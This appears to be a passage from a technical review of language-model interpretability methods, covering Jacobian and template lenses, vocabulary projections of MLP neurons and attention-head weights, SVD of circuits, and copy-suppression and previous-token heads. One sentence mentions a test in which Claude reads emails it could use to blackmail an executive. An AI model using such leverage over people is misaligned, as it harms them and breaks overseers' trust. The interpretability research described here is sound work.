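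Yan and colleagues measured the error of this approximation in Qwen3-8B and found it was largest in the early layers, which may explain why the J-lens is unreadable there. Gurnee and colleagues leave open a second explanation, that early layers contain little the model could put into words. Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians. In most of these pairs, a position acts on itself or a close neighbour, or one of the two is among the few positions that influence many others or are influenced by many. Keeping only the strongest 10 to 20 per cent of positions improved the lens, so most positions in the average seem to add noise.

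### J-lens vectors, the J-space and the swap

The J-lens also gives each token a direction at each layer, the token's row of $W_U J_\ell$, which Gurnee and colleagues call a J-lens vector. Apart from normalisation, a token's score is the inner product of its J-lens vector with the state. In the toy model with exchanged coordinates, the J-lens vectors are $(0,1)$ for "cat", $(1,0)$ for "dog" and $(0.5,0.5)$ for "the".

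A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so J-lens vectors overlap, and their combinations can reach every point in the stream. The toy state $(1,2)$ can be written as two parts "cat" plus one part "dog", or as one part "cat" plus two parts "the". We need a further restriction to say that a state consists of particular words.

Gurnee and colleagues restrict the number of words and the signs of their weights. For a chosen number $k$, usually at most 25, the J-space is the set of all vectors of the form

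$$\sum_{t\in S} c_t v_t,\qquad |S|=k,\quad c_t\ge 0,$$

where $v_t$ is the J-lens vector of token $t$ and $S$ can be any set of $k$ tokens. Each choice of $S$ gives a cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones. The nearest point in it to a given state is that state's J-space component, which they approximate with a search algorithm called gradient pursuit.

Despite its name, the J-space is not a linear subspace, which would contain every sum and multiple of its members, including negative multiples. With $k=1$, the toy J-space consists of three rays from the origin. It contains $(0,1)$ and $(2,0)$ but not their sum $(2,1)$ or the negative multiple $(0,-1)$. A claim that some computation lies outside the J-space means that a few J-lens vectors with positive weights approximate the relevant states poorly. It can't mean that the computation uses dimensions the J-lens vectors don't reach,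 because the full set of them spans the whole stream.

The word whose ray is closest to the state can also differ from the top word in the readout. For the state $(1,2)$, "cat" has the highest score, but the ray for "the" is the nearest of the three. This can happen because a word's score depends on both the length and direction of its J-lens vector, while the distance to its ray depends only on the direction.

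J-lens vectors also make it possible to replace one concept with another. Let $V=[v_s\;v_t]$ contain the vectors of a source token and a target token as columns, and let $V^{\dagger}$ be the pseudoinverse of $V$, which accounts for their overlap. The lens-coordinate swap computes how much of each vector the state contains and exchanges the two amounts:

$$c=V^{\dagger}h,\qquad h_{\text{new}}=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big),$$

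where $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. The part of $h$ perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. For the toy state $(1,2)$, the amounts of "cat" and "dog" are 2 and 1. After the swap they are 1 and 2, which gives the state $(2,1)$. The last layer turns this into $(1,2)$, and the model outputs "dog". In Claude, swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the predicted number of legs from 8 to 6.

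### Comparing the three lenses

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a known single-token word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The sets cover two-step factual questions, associations, questions in other languages, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming couplets and misspelled words. They counted the word as recovered if it ranked among the top $k$ tokens at any layer, at one position chosen in advance. They then combined the results for many values of $k$ into one score.

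| Measure | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of the intermediate word | middle | lowest | highest on all six sets |
| Change in output after ablating the word's vector, on two-step questions | about half that of the J-lens | about half that of the J-lens | largest |
| Success of swaps between two intermediates, in three model sizes | lower | lower | highest |
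| Agreement with the model's final prediction | middle at most layers | best at every layer | worst at most layers |

The J-lens did slightly better than the logit lens on two-step questions and associations, and much better on the other four sets. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on associations and couplets. At the tested positions in these two sets, the next token is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token is unlikely to show the intermediate word.

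The tests suit vocabulary lenses because each test involves an intermediate with a one-token name. J-lens vectors also come from derivatives of the output, so ablating them should change the output more than ablating other directions. The swap is stronger evidence than ablation because it succeeds only if the model then computes the answer that fits the new intermediate.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating that paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, including the claim that the logit lens and the J-lens both find intermediate variables and that the J-lens does so better.

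### Concepts longer than one token

All three lenses can name only single tokens. In a test where Claude reads emails that it could use to blackmail an executive, the J-lens shows the fragment "black". To reach longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to $w$ and stop just before it, without using the word anywhere. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged its states at the last position to get $\mu_w$. The direction for the word is then

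$$t_w=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the states over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This direction separates states in which the model is about to say $w$ from states in which it is about to say something else. By Stein's lemma, it would approximate a J-lens vector if activations were Gaussian and the prediction depended only on this one state.

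The template lens shows "blackmail" directly. Swapping the Tchaikovsky and Beethoven templates changes Claude's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of the two names, does not. On 126 multi-step questions, the J-lens recovered intermediates less often the more tokens they had, while the template lens did about equally well on intermediates of one to four tokens.

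But the template lens is a predictor, like the tuned lens, and it sometimes shows the answer before the intermediate steps. It also ranks some words near the top in many texts where they seem irrelevant, and the researchers removed these from the vocabulary. Even at the last layer, its top ten words included the model's next word only 67 per cent of the time. Each template takes a few hundred runs of the model, and someone has to choose the words in advance, so a longer word list doesn't help with a quantity that nobody has thought to name.

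### Do language models think in English?

Researchers have used lens readouts to debate which language a multilingual model works in. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-2 while it translated the French word "fleur" into Chinese. The lens decoded the last layer as the correct Chinese character, but intermediate layers as "flower". Ostrow and colleagues summarise this work as showing that multilingual models pass through an English-like space before they produce the target language.

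Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). At intermediate layers, the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, as well as the word "Chinese". When they intervened by swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long"). They suggest that the model "in some sense 'thinks in English'" and represents the output language separately.

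He and colleagues tested whether the English words come from the model or from the lens. They fitted some J-lenses on English web text and others on Chinese, then applied them to the same states for 80 prompts. On a Chinese question about the capital of the United Kingdom, the English-fitted lens gave "London" at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, and the Chinese-fitted lens gave 伦敦, the Chinese name for London. The table shows how often two lenses ranked different tokens first in Ministral-3-8B. The figures for English against Chinese come from the first of two pairs of lenses; both pairs gave similar results.

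| Texts used to fit the two lenses | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and other English texts | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Chinese and other Chinese texts | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

The disagreement between lenses fitted on different languages is not just sampling noise. On Qwen, English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51 to 80 per cent of prompts, depending on the layer. English and German lenses disagreed on as many as 87 per cent, although the two languages share an alphabet. Using 300 texts per lens instead of 100 made little difference. For 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the English lens produced mostly Latin script and the Chinese lens mostly Chinese script, though this split was less common with 300 texts.

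The readout also depends on the correction method. He et al. fitted a regression related to the tuned lens, using the same English texts as the J-lens. The two methods ranked different tokens first on 49 to 92 per cent of prompts.

To find out whether such readouts have anything in common, He and colleagues developed Sparse Readout Prism. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of on activations, and so writes each token's vector as a sum of shared directions:

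$$w_v=\mu+\sum_i z_{v,i}\,d_i+r_v.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average row, each $d_i$ is a direction that many tokens can share, most coefficients $z_{v,i}$ are zero, and $r_v$ is the part left unexplained. If $\tilde h$ is the state after the lens's correction and normalisation, direction $i$ contributes $z_{v,i}\,\tilde h^{\top}d_i$ to the token's logit. For "bug" in a sentence about a software crash, the largest contributions come from directions related to software defects, although the same token can also mean an insect. Across six models, the method reproduced between 72 and 81 per cent of the tested logit differences with the correct sign and an error of less than half.

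The same direction contributed most to both "London" and 伦敦. When the English and Chinese J-lenses ranked different tokens first, the two tokens shared their main direction in 44 per cent of cases on Qwen and about 60 per cent on Ministral. The lenses' top tokens therefore often differ in language but share much of their content. This overlap is partial, and it was weakest at the earliest layer tested, where the top tokens on Qwen shared their main direction on 26 per cent of prompts. The directions the method finds also depend on the autoencoder's settings and random seed.

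These results weaken the argument from the readout alone, since English words may appear because of the text used to fit the lens. They don't account for the swap's effect, because the swap changed a Chinese answer by changing the state along directions labelled with English words. But the swap doesn't show that those directions are specifically English. A lens fitted on Chinese text might give nearly the same directions Chinese labels, and repeating the swap with that lens could test this. The evidence suggests that Claude uses a representation of bigness when it answers in Chinese, but doesn't establish whether that representation is specifically English.

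### Is there a correct readout?

The correct answer for a readout at the last layer is the model's actual prediction. In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) also propose a correct answer for earlier layers. They define a concept as a region, or a union of regions, in the space of possible states, rather than as a direction. Their argument starts from networks with piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides its input space into regions and computes one linear function in each.

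Their Geometric Lens runs a state through the remaining layers while blocking all attention to other positions, and labels the state with the resulting token. It needs no training or corpus, so its labels can't differ depending on whether it was fitted to English or Chinese text.

This makes the label unique but doesn't show that it is the state's meaning. Many current models use smooth non-linearities instead of ReLU, and Golden found that the exact linear description of such a model holds only at the input, not in a region around it. The lens also puts the model in an artificial situation, since later layers normally receive information from other positions.

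In the GPT-2 example from the previous section, the model kept a trace of the first "plasma" and copied the word later. The Geometric Lens would show what the model predicts right after the first "plasma" if nothing more arrived from elsewhere in the text. It wouldn't show that a later position will use the trace. The J-lens includes effects on later positions, but only as an average over many texts, few of which will repeat that phrase.

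## Reading attention heads and feed-forward layers from their weights

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens read states, which the model computes anew for each text, whereas its weights stay the same. Many of the weights form vectors as wide as the residual stream, or matrices that turn one such vector into another, so researchers can use the unembedding matrix to translate them into words without running the model. The results don't depend on which texts a researcher thought to try. But they describe what a component could do, not what it does on a given text.

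### MLP neurons as lists of promoted words

An MLP adds the vector $\sum_i m_i v_i$ to the residual stream, where $v_i$ is neuron $i$'s column of $W_{\text{out}}$ and $m_i$ is its activation on the current text. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, multiplied each $v_i$ by the unembedding matrix. If we ignore normalisation, neuron $i$ adds $m_i\,w_t^{\top}v_i$ to the logit of token $t$, where $w_t$ is the token's unembedding vector. Only $m_i$ depends on the text, so each neuron has a fixed list of tokens it promotes, and its activation determines how strongly it promotes them. One neuron in GPT-2 promotes "kg", "percent", "yards" and "pounds", and another promotes "which", "whose" and "whom".

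To find out how common such neurons are, Geva and colleagues sampled ten per layer from GPT-2 and from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students looked at each neuron's top 30 tokens and marked any pattern that covered at least four of them. They also did this for random vectors with the same mean and spread as the neurons' vectors, and for the combined output of whole MLP layers. The table shows the share of top tokens that fitted a pattern. The figures for neurons and whole layers exclude patterns of stopwords (very common words such as "the") or punctuation.

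| Projected vector | GPT-2 | Wikipedia model |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vector | 16% | 22.7% |
| Output of a whole MLP layer | 11.8% | 19.7% |

People evidently find some patterns even in random vectors, so part of the figure for real neurons would appear for any vectors. The difference is still large, and in GPT-2 it is larger for patterns of meaning. These covered 24.9 per cent of the tokens for neurons and 4 per cent for random vectors. The bottom row shows that a layer's total output can be unreadable even when its parts are readable. When stopwords and punctuation count as patterns, the figures for whole layers rise to 46 and 39.4 per cent, so much of what a layer's total output shows is common words.

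Geva and colleagues also provide some causal evidence. They picked ten GPT-2 neurons whose lists contained words like "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at a high value. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, though the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

A few neurons seem to have a function that can't be guessed from the tokens they promote. These neurons are in the upper layers and promote very unlikely tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that they pass on a prediction the model has already made without changing its top candidates.

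### Token-to-token tables

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the projection to all of a transformer's weight matrices, including those of the attention heads. Let $\hat h = W_U h$ be the token scores of a state $h$. Because the vocabulary is larger than the stream is wide, there is normally a matrix $L$ with $LW_U=I$, which recovers the state from its scores: $h=L\hat h$. Substituting this into the formulas for a head gives

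$$W_U W_O W_V h_j=\big(W_U W_O W_V L\big)\,\hat h_j,\qquad h_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K h_j=\hat h_i^{\top}\big(L^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K L\big)\,\hat h_j.$$

Each bracket is a table with one row and one column per vocabulary token, or about 2.5 billion entries for GPT-2. The rewriting is exact whether or not the entries mean anything, so experiments are needed to find out if they do.

In practice, Dar and colleagues replaced $L$ with the transpose $W_U^{\top}$. Nobody can read 50,000 scores, so they kept only the highest ones, and the top scores from an exact inverse turned out to represent a vector poorly. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so $W_U^{\top}=W_E$ and the tables become

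$$\text{OV table}=W_U\,W_O W_V\,W_E,\qquad \text{QK table}=W_E^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}W_K\,W_E.$$

An entry in the OV table measures how much attending to one token's embedding raises another token's logit. An entry in the QK table measures how strongly a position holding one token's embedding attends to a position holding another's.

Suppose the three-token toy model has a head with the OV circuit $-I$, which subtracts whatever it attends to. If the model embeds and unembeds tokens with the same vectors, its OV table is:

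| Change in the logit of | Attending to "cat" | Attending to "dog" | Attending to "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| dog | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| the | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Attending to "cat" lowers the logit for "cat" the most, and attending to "dog" lowers the logit for "dog" the most. The vector for "the" is shorter and lies between the other two, so attending to it lowers all three logits equally.

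Dar and colleagues chose a few of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads by hand and listed their top token pairs. They found heads whose pairs concerned gender, geography, spelling or parts of words. Because these heads were hand-picked, we can't infer from them how many heads are readable. A test on BERT gives broader support. Dar and colleagues took BERT models trained from different random seeds, projected their weights onto the shared vocabulary and matched the layers whose projections were most alike. Layers tended to match the layer with the same number in the other model, whereas the matching looked random without the projection.

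### Splitting a matrix into its main directions

A table with billions of entries is hard to survey, and a single neuron often mixes several topics. Beren Millidge and Sid Black (2022) therefore looked for better units inside each matrix. They used the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$M=\sum_{k}\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0.$$

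Each piece measures how much of the direction $v_k$ the input contains, multiplies the result by the singular value $\sigma_k$, and writes that amount of $u_k$. The $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $v_k$. The method has four steps:

1. Take an OV circuit, or the input or output matrix of an MLP.
2. Compute its SVD.
3. Choose the set of singular vectors that has the width of the residual stream, and multiply each vector by the unembedding matrix.
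4. List the highest-scoring tokens, then the lowest-scoring ones, because flipping the signs of both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves the matrix unchanged.

In one head in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium, separate directions corresponded to words for writing, recordings, newspapers and journals, and social media. In another head in the same layer, one direction had fire at one end and ice at the other. Millidge and Black estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of the top 50 directions in the later layers were highly interpretable.

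They labelled 960 directions by hand, 40 from the input matrix of each of GPT-2 medium's 24 MLPs, which took about six hours. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its top tokens shared one theme, and rejected directions that mixed several themes. The interpretable share rose almost steadily with depth. Most directions in early layers had no clear theme, and more directions there than in later layers concerned punctuation, word fragments or grammatical classes such as adverbs ending in "-ly".

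The first direction, which has the largest singular value, was usually uninterpretable. It typically had the most common words in the vocabulary at one end and the rarest at the other. The directions right after it were the most readable, and later ones were less readable.

Millidge and Black also asked GPT-3 to name the theme of each list and used a second prompt to check its answer. In GPT-2 small, medium and large, this method classed about 40 to 50 per cent of directions as interpretable in early MLPs and 80 to 90 per cent in late ones. But the share stayed at about 70 to 80 per cent from the first direction to the thirtieth, which contradicts the hand labels. They call this a major inconsistency and note that GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists. For the OV circuits, they give examples but no count.

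In a control test, the same method found no themes in matrices of random numbers. This shows that trained weights differ from noise, but the themes could still come partly from the unembedding matrix. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applied SVD to that matrix alone and also found coherent word lists. In GPT-OSS-120B, one direction yields software terms such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies", and the leading direction yields punctuation and common words, much like the first direction of many heads. A weight vector partly aligned with one of these directions, for any reason, would produce a coherent list. Random vectors with the same alignment would therefore be a stricter control than plain noise.

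Removing a direction from the weights gives more direct evidence. When Millidge and Black subtracted $\sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$ for the fire direction, the log-probability of "fire" on a prompt that called for it fell much more than when they removed other directions. Removing the ice direction raised the log-probability of "fire". But a single edit rarely changed the model's overall behavior, because many layers contribute to the same prediction.

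### Are singular vectors the right units?

Readers of the 2022 work raised several objections, including one about near-equal singular values. If $\sigma_1=\sigma_2$, any rotation of the first two directions gives an equally valid decomposition, and if the two values are close, a little noise in the weights can mix the directions.

In the toy head, the word lists depend on an arbitrary choice of directions, because both singular values of $-I$ are 1. One valid choice is $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which rank "cat" and "dog" first, respectively. Another valid choice for the same head is $(0.71,0.71)$, which gives all three tokens the same score, and $(0.71,-0.71)$, which contrasts "cat" with "dog".

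Millidge answered that the original plot of singular values was misleading. A GPT-2 medium head has only 64 non-zero singular values, and the sudden drop after the 64th made those values look equal. In a new plot, they were reasonably well spaced. That makes severe mixing less likely, though a direct test would add noise to the weights and check whether the lists change. Another option is to avoid relying on individual directions. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) finds a head's representative tokens by projecting the unembedding matrix onto the whole subspace the head uses. That subspace stays the same when directions rotate within it.

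Arbitrary directions may also explain why Millidge and Black report much less success with QK circuits than with OV circuits and MLPs. They hypothesize that QK circuits do syntactic work. Their example is induction heads, which match a token to an earlier copy of itself, whatever the token is, and would therefore produce meaningless lists.

A non-semantic computation can still be readable from the vocabulary. For example, a toy QK circuit equal to $I$ attends to tokens that match the current one. This rule is easy to see in the circuit's token table, where the largest entries pair "cat" with "cat" and "dog" with "dog". The word lists don't show it, because the circuit's singular values are all equal, which makes the lists arbitrary. Position is harder to read because neither format has an entry for it.

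Another objection is that SVD can't return enough directions. The number it finds is at most the rank of the matrix, which is 64 for each of these heads, and they are all perpendicular. If a model packs thousands of overlapping features into the stream, most of them can't have their own singular vector. Even the toy model has more tokens (three) than dimensions (two).

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split neurons in a way that avoids this limit. Their method, ROTATE, starts from a neuron's weight vector $w$ and searches for a nearby vector $v$ that affects a few tokens strongly and most tokens hardly at all. It measures this with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has a few extreme values, and minimises

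$$-\lambda\log\big(1+\text{Kurt}(W_U v)\big)+1-\cos(w,v).$$

The last two terms keep $v$ close to $w$. After each search, the method masks the tokens that stood out and starts again, for 50 rounds per weight vector. The resulting "vocabulary channels" can overlap.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. A language model described each channel from its top tokens and the texts that matched it best. The model then wrote new texts, some that fitted the description and some that didn't. A channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others did. Between 46 and 71 per cent of channels passed, compared with 33 to 49 per cent for features from sparse autoencoders and 17 to 25 per cent for a random baseline.

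Taking a neuron's top tokens, masking them and then taking the next ones did no better than chance on Gemma. The vocabulary can therefore describe much of what activates these neurons, but a plain list of top tokens misses most of it. Avrahamy and colleagues chose layers where the weights align well with the vocabulary, so the scores may be lower in other layers.

### Which directions does a task need?

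A commenter on Millidge and Black's work asked how the network would behave if every uninterpretable direction were removed, or every interpretable one. Nobody had tried either experiment. If the model still worked without the uninterpretable directions, the interpretable ones would account for its behaviour.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, ran a related experiment on GPT-2 small. They decomposed the QK and OV circuits and both MLP matrices and gave each direction a weight $m_k$ between 0 and 1. Then they trained these weights to preserve the model's predictions while switching off as many directions as possible:

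$$\min_m\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,p_m\big)+\lambda\sum_k m_k.$$

When a direction in the OV or MLP matrices is switched off, it still receives an input, taken from a similar prompt with a different answer. This keeps the network's states within their usual range. One task was to complete a sentence in which two named people go somewhere and one gives something to the other, whose name is the correct next word. The other two tasks were choosing a pronoun and continuing a span of years with a later year.

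| Task | Directions switched off | Accuracy before and after | Same top prediction as the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 91.3% | 79% → 70% | 77% |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 77% → 75% | 86% |
| Later year | 95.2% | not given | 33% |

A small share of directions can reproduce much of the full model's behaviour on names and pronouns, but on years the reduced model usually gives a different top answer. Choosing the directions with the largest singular values worked worse than the trained selection, which is a reason not to judge a head by its top few word lists.

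Ahmad and colleagues also studied head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, counting from zero), which helps copy the name. They interpreted its directions by measuring how strongly each token in real prompts activated them. One direction separates names from actions, with activations of +2.78 for "Mary" and −4.33 for "went". The top direction responds to whichever token comes first in the text, which a list of words couldn't have shown because any word can come first.

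The experiment doesn't answer the commenter's question because it sorts directions by how much a task needs them, without testing whether the needed ones are readable. A direction that is useless for completing names may also be essential for another task.

### Mapping heads by the relations they implement

Word lists from singular vectors have another weakness, which Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, point out: they don't pair inputs with outputs. A list of countries and capitals doesn't tell us whether a head turns France into Paris or Paris into France. Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS, goes back to the OV table and checks it against known pairs. For a relation $R$ with a set $D_R$ of pairs such as (France, Paris), a head's score is the share of pairs whose target is among the top $k$ entries for its source:

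$$\phi_R=\frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R}\mathbb{1}\big[t\in\text{top-}k(s)\big].$$

A head counts as implementing the relation if it scores at least 15 per cent, a threshold set by comparison with untrained heads. For most relations, $k$ is 10, except in the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies and use 25. Reversing the sign of the table finds heads that suppress the target.

Elhelo and Geva applied this method to 20 relations in six models, the largest being Llama-3.1 70B. They then ran the models on short prompts and checked whether each head's actual output promoted the target. In Llama-3.1 8B, the scores from the weights and from the runs correlated at 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations when the head attended only to the source word. The correlation was sometimes weaker with ordinary context, falling from 0.67 to 0.36 for naming a word's last letter.

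They also removed a relation's highest-scoring heads, up to 150 of them, and compared the damage with the removal of equally many random heads. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Accuracy of the full model | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after removing the relation's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% → 90% |
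| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83% → 79% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% | 91% → 74% |
| Copying a name | 100% | 24% | 100% | 90% → 92% |
| Copying a token | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95% → 88% |

The tables identified heads that the model needs, and the damage was fairly specific. The drops were often smaller in the Llama-3.1 models but still exceeded both controls for 9 of 11 relations. Copying tokens and naming first letters don't depend on meaning, so these results also show that some non-semantic operations can be read from weights.

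For heads that match no relation on the list, Elhelo and Geva generated descriptions automatically. For each head, they took the 30 tokens that the OV circuit amplifies most, listed the top five outputs for each token, and asked GPT-4o to name a pattern or answer that there was none. GPT-4o named a pattern for 62 per cent of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60 to 96 per cent in middle and upper layers and 20 to 60 per cent in the early and last ones. In 80 per cent of cases, human judges found that GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern was present. In a sample of 107 described heads, 38 per cent of the operations were semantic, 36 per cent were algorithmic, such as capitalising a word, and 26 per cent were linguistic, such as completing a word fragment.

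The 62 per cent is the share of heads with a nameable pattern among their strongest outputs, and these heads may do other things as well. MAPS does not analyse the QK circuit, so it can show that a head would map "France" to "Paris" but not when the head would attend to "France".

### A head readable on both sides

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analyses both circuits of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. The same rule applies to almost any word, so it depends on repetition rather than meaning.

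In GPT-2 small, the first MLP changes each token's vector so much that the raw embedding is a poor guide to what later heads receive. McDougall and colleagues therefore used the output of that MLP, $\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$, to stand for the tokens a head attends to. The OV table is then

$$W_U\,W_O W_V\,\text{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes its logit one of the ten that fall the most. The toy head $-I$ has the same pattern. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the", which tend to have shorter output vectors, as "the" does in the toy model. In real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78 per cent of cases.

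The QK table needs different vectors on its two sides. The position doing the attending holds a prediction, so McDougall and colleagues represented it with the unembedding vector of the predicted token:

$$W_U\,W_Q^{\top}W_K\,\text{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

For 95.7 per cent of tokens, the largest entry in the token's row is the one for the token itself. A position that predicts "love" therefore attends most to an earlier "love". The match was much weaker with $\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$ on both sides, which is the natural choice for a head that looks for copies of the current token, so someone who built only that table could have missed the rule.

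To measure how much of the head this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the logit lens ranked as the most likely next words. From each of those outputs, they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They replaced the rest with averages and compared the change in the model's predictions, $D_{\text{kept}}$, with the change from averaging out the head's whole direct effect, $D_{\text{removed}}$:

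$$1-\frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}=76.9\%.$$

This is an unusually complete account of one component across ordinary text, but the figure depends on the measure. The same procedure recovers 45 per cent when the measure is the absolute change in the model's error on each token. It also recovers more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so a high score is weak evidence that a head's main function is copy suppression, and the tables are more specific evidence.

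The head also suppresses variants of the attended word. When the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't first, the most suppressed token was usually a related form, such as "prison" for "prisons". McDougall and colleagues call this semantic copy suppression, though their criteria concern form: capital letters, spaces, plurals, shared roots and how words split into tokens.

### Do heads receive anything like a token embedding?

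A token table shows how a head would respond to token vectors alone. By layer 10, the residual stream also contains the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs, so the table can't show whether a head there responds to the token vector or to those outputs.

The 76.9 per cent figure for head 10.7 uses the head's real attention weights for the tokens it keeps, so it doesn't show whether token vectors can predict those weights. To test this, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention to each earlier token from only the part of the current state that lies along that token's unembedding vector. With the OV circuit unchanged, this recovered only 25 per cent of the effect. Including related word forms, and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, raised the share to 61 per cent.

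There is a similar gap in what the head reads from the tokens it attends to. In the cases where the head helped most, it gave its most-attended tokens an average weight of 0.21. Replacing what it read at those tokens with only the part along their $\text{MLP}_0$ vectors typically lowered the weight by 0.09. In the name-completion task, the earlier heads that copy the name also write a component perpendicular to the name's output vector. This component has slightly more influence on where head 10.7 attends than the part along the vector, and McDougall and colleagues don't know what it represents. Even for a head whose two tables fit a simple rule almost perfectly, much of the input that controls its attention has no label in the vocabulary.

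The problem is probably worse for some words than for others. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed 800 words in the same 128 sentence templates and compared each word's states across the sentences. They also measured how much each word alone shifts a model's answers to a set of questions. In Llama 3.2-1B, words that shift the answers a lot, such as famous names, kept fairly similar states across sentences, while words that shift them little took in more from the surrounding text. A fixed token vector should therefore represent "Newton" better than "he" in the middle of the network.

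Cho and colleagues studied ten models of up to 32 billion parameters. They interpret the singular vectors of QK and OV circuits by examining which states activate them in real text, as researchers do with SAE features. This can reveal inputs that have no name in the vocabulary, but it requires running the model, so the results again depend on which texts the researchers choose.

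## Heads that match positions and copy tokens

To repeat a phrase from earlier in a text, a model has to find where it appeared and retrieve the token that came next. Neither step depends on meaning, and models can do both with strings of random tokens. Researchers have worked out in unusual detail which attention heads do this and how, so we can compare the known steps with what a vocabulary projection shows.

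### Previous-token heads

A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that earlier token into the current position. After the head runs on "cat dog", the position of "dog" also contains information that "cat" came before it.

The QK circuit of such a head matches positions rather than tokens. Elhage and colleagues explain how this can work in models that add a position vector to the residual stream. If the position vectors follow sine waves, moving one step along the text rotates the vector by a fixed angle. A QK circuit that contains this rotation gives the highest score to the previous position. Rotary models encode relative positions in the attention layers, which makes the same match easier, but neither version appears in a token table.

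The OV circuit writes the previous token's identity in a form that later heads can use. This form doesn't have to resemble the token's output vector, since most of the residual stream's dimensions have little effect on the output scores.

Real heads don't fit this description exactly. The previous-token head that Elhage and colleagues studied in a two-layer model also attended a little to the current token and to the token two back. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a model in which several heads attend to the previous token, and even the strongest puts only about 60 per cent of its attention there. These heads' OV circuits read from parts of the stream that overlap about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less. The effect is weak, but it suggests that the heads copy different information about the previous token. If so, removing one head would remove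 only some of that information.

### A tag that the logit lens misses

We extend the toy model to four dimensions to see what such a record looks like through a lens. The first two coordinates hold the identity of the current token, $(1,0)$ for "cat" and $(0,1)$ for "dog". The last two hold a tag that identifies the previous token in the same way. The unembedding matrix uses only the first two coordinates, so the output vectors are $(1,0,0,0)$ for "cat", $(0,1,0,0)$ for "dog" and $(0.5,0.5,0,0)$ for "the".

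Given the text "cat dog cat", a model that continues the pattern should predict "dog". The previous-token head copies each token's identity into the tag of the next position. Nothing comes before the first token, so we let the head write nothing there.

| Position | State before the head | State after the head | Logits for cat, dog, the (before and after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "cat" | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0.5 |
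| 2, "dog" | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 1, 0.5 |
| 3, "cat" | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 0, 0.5 |

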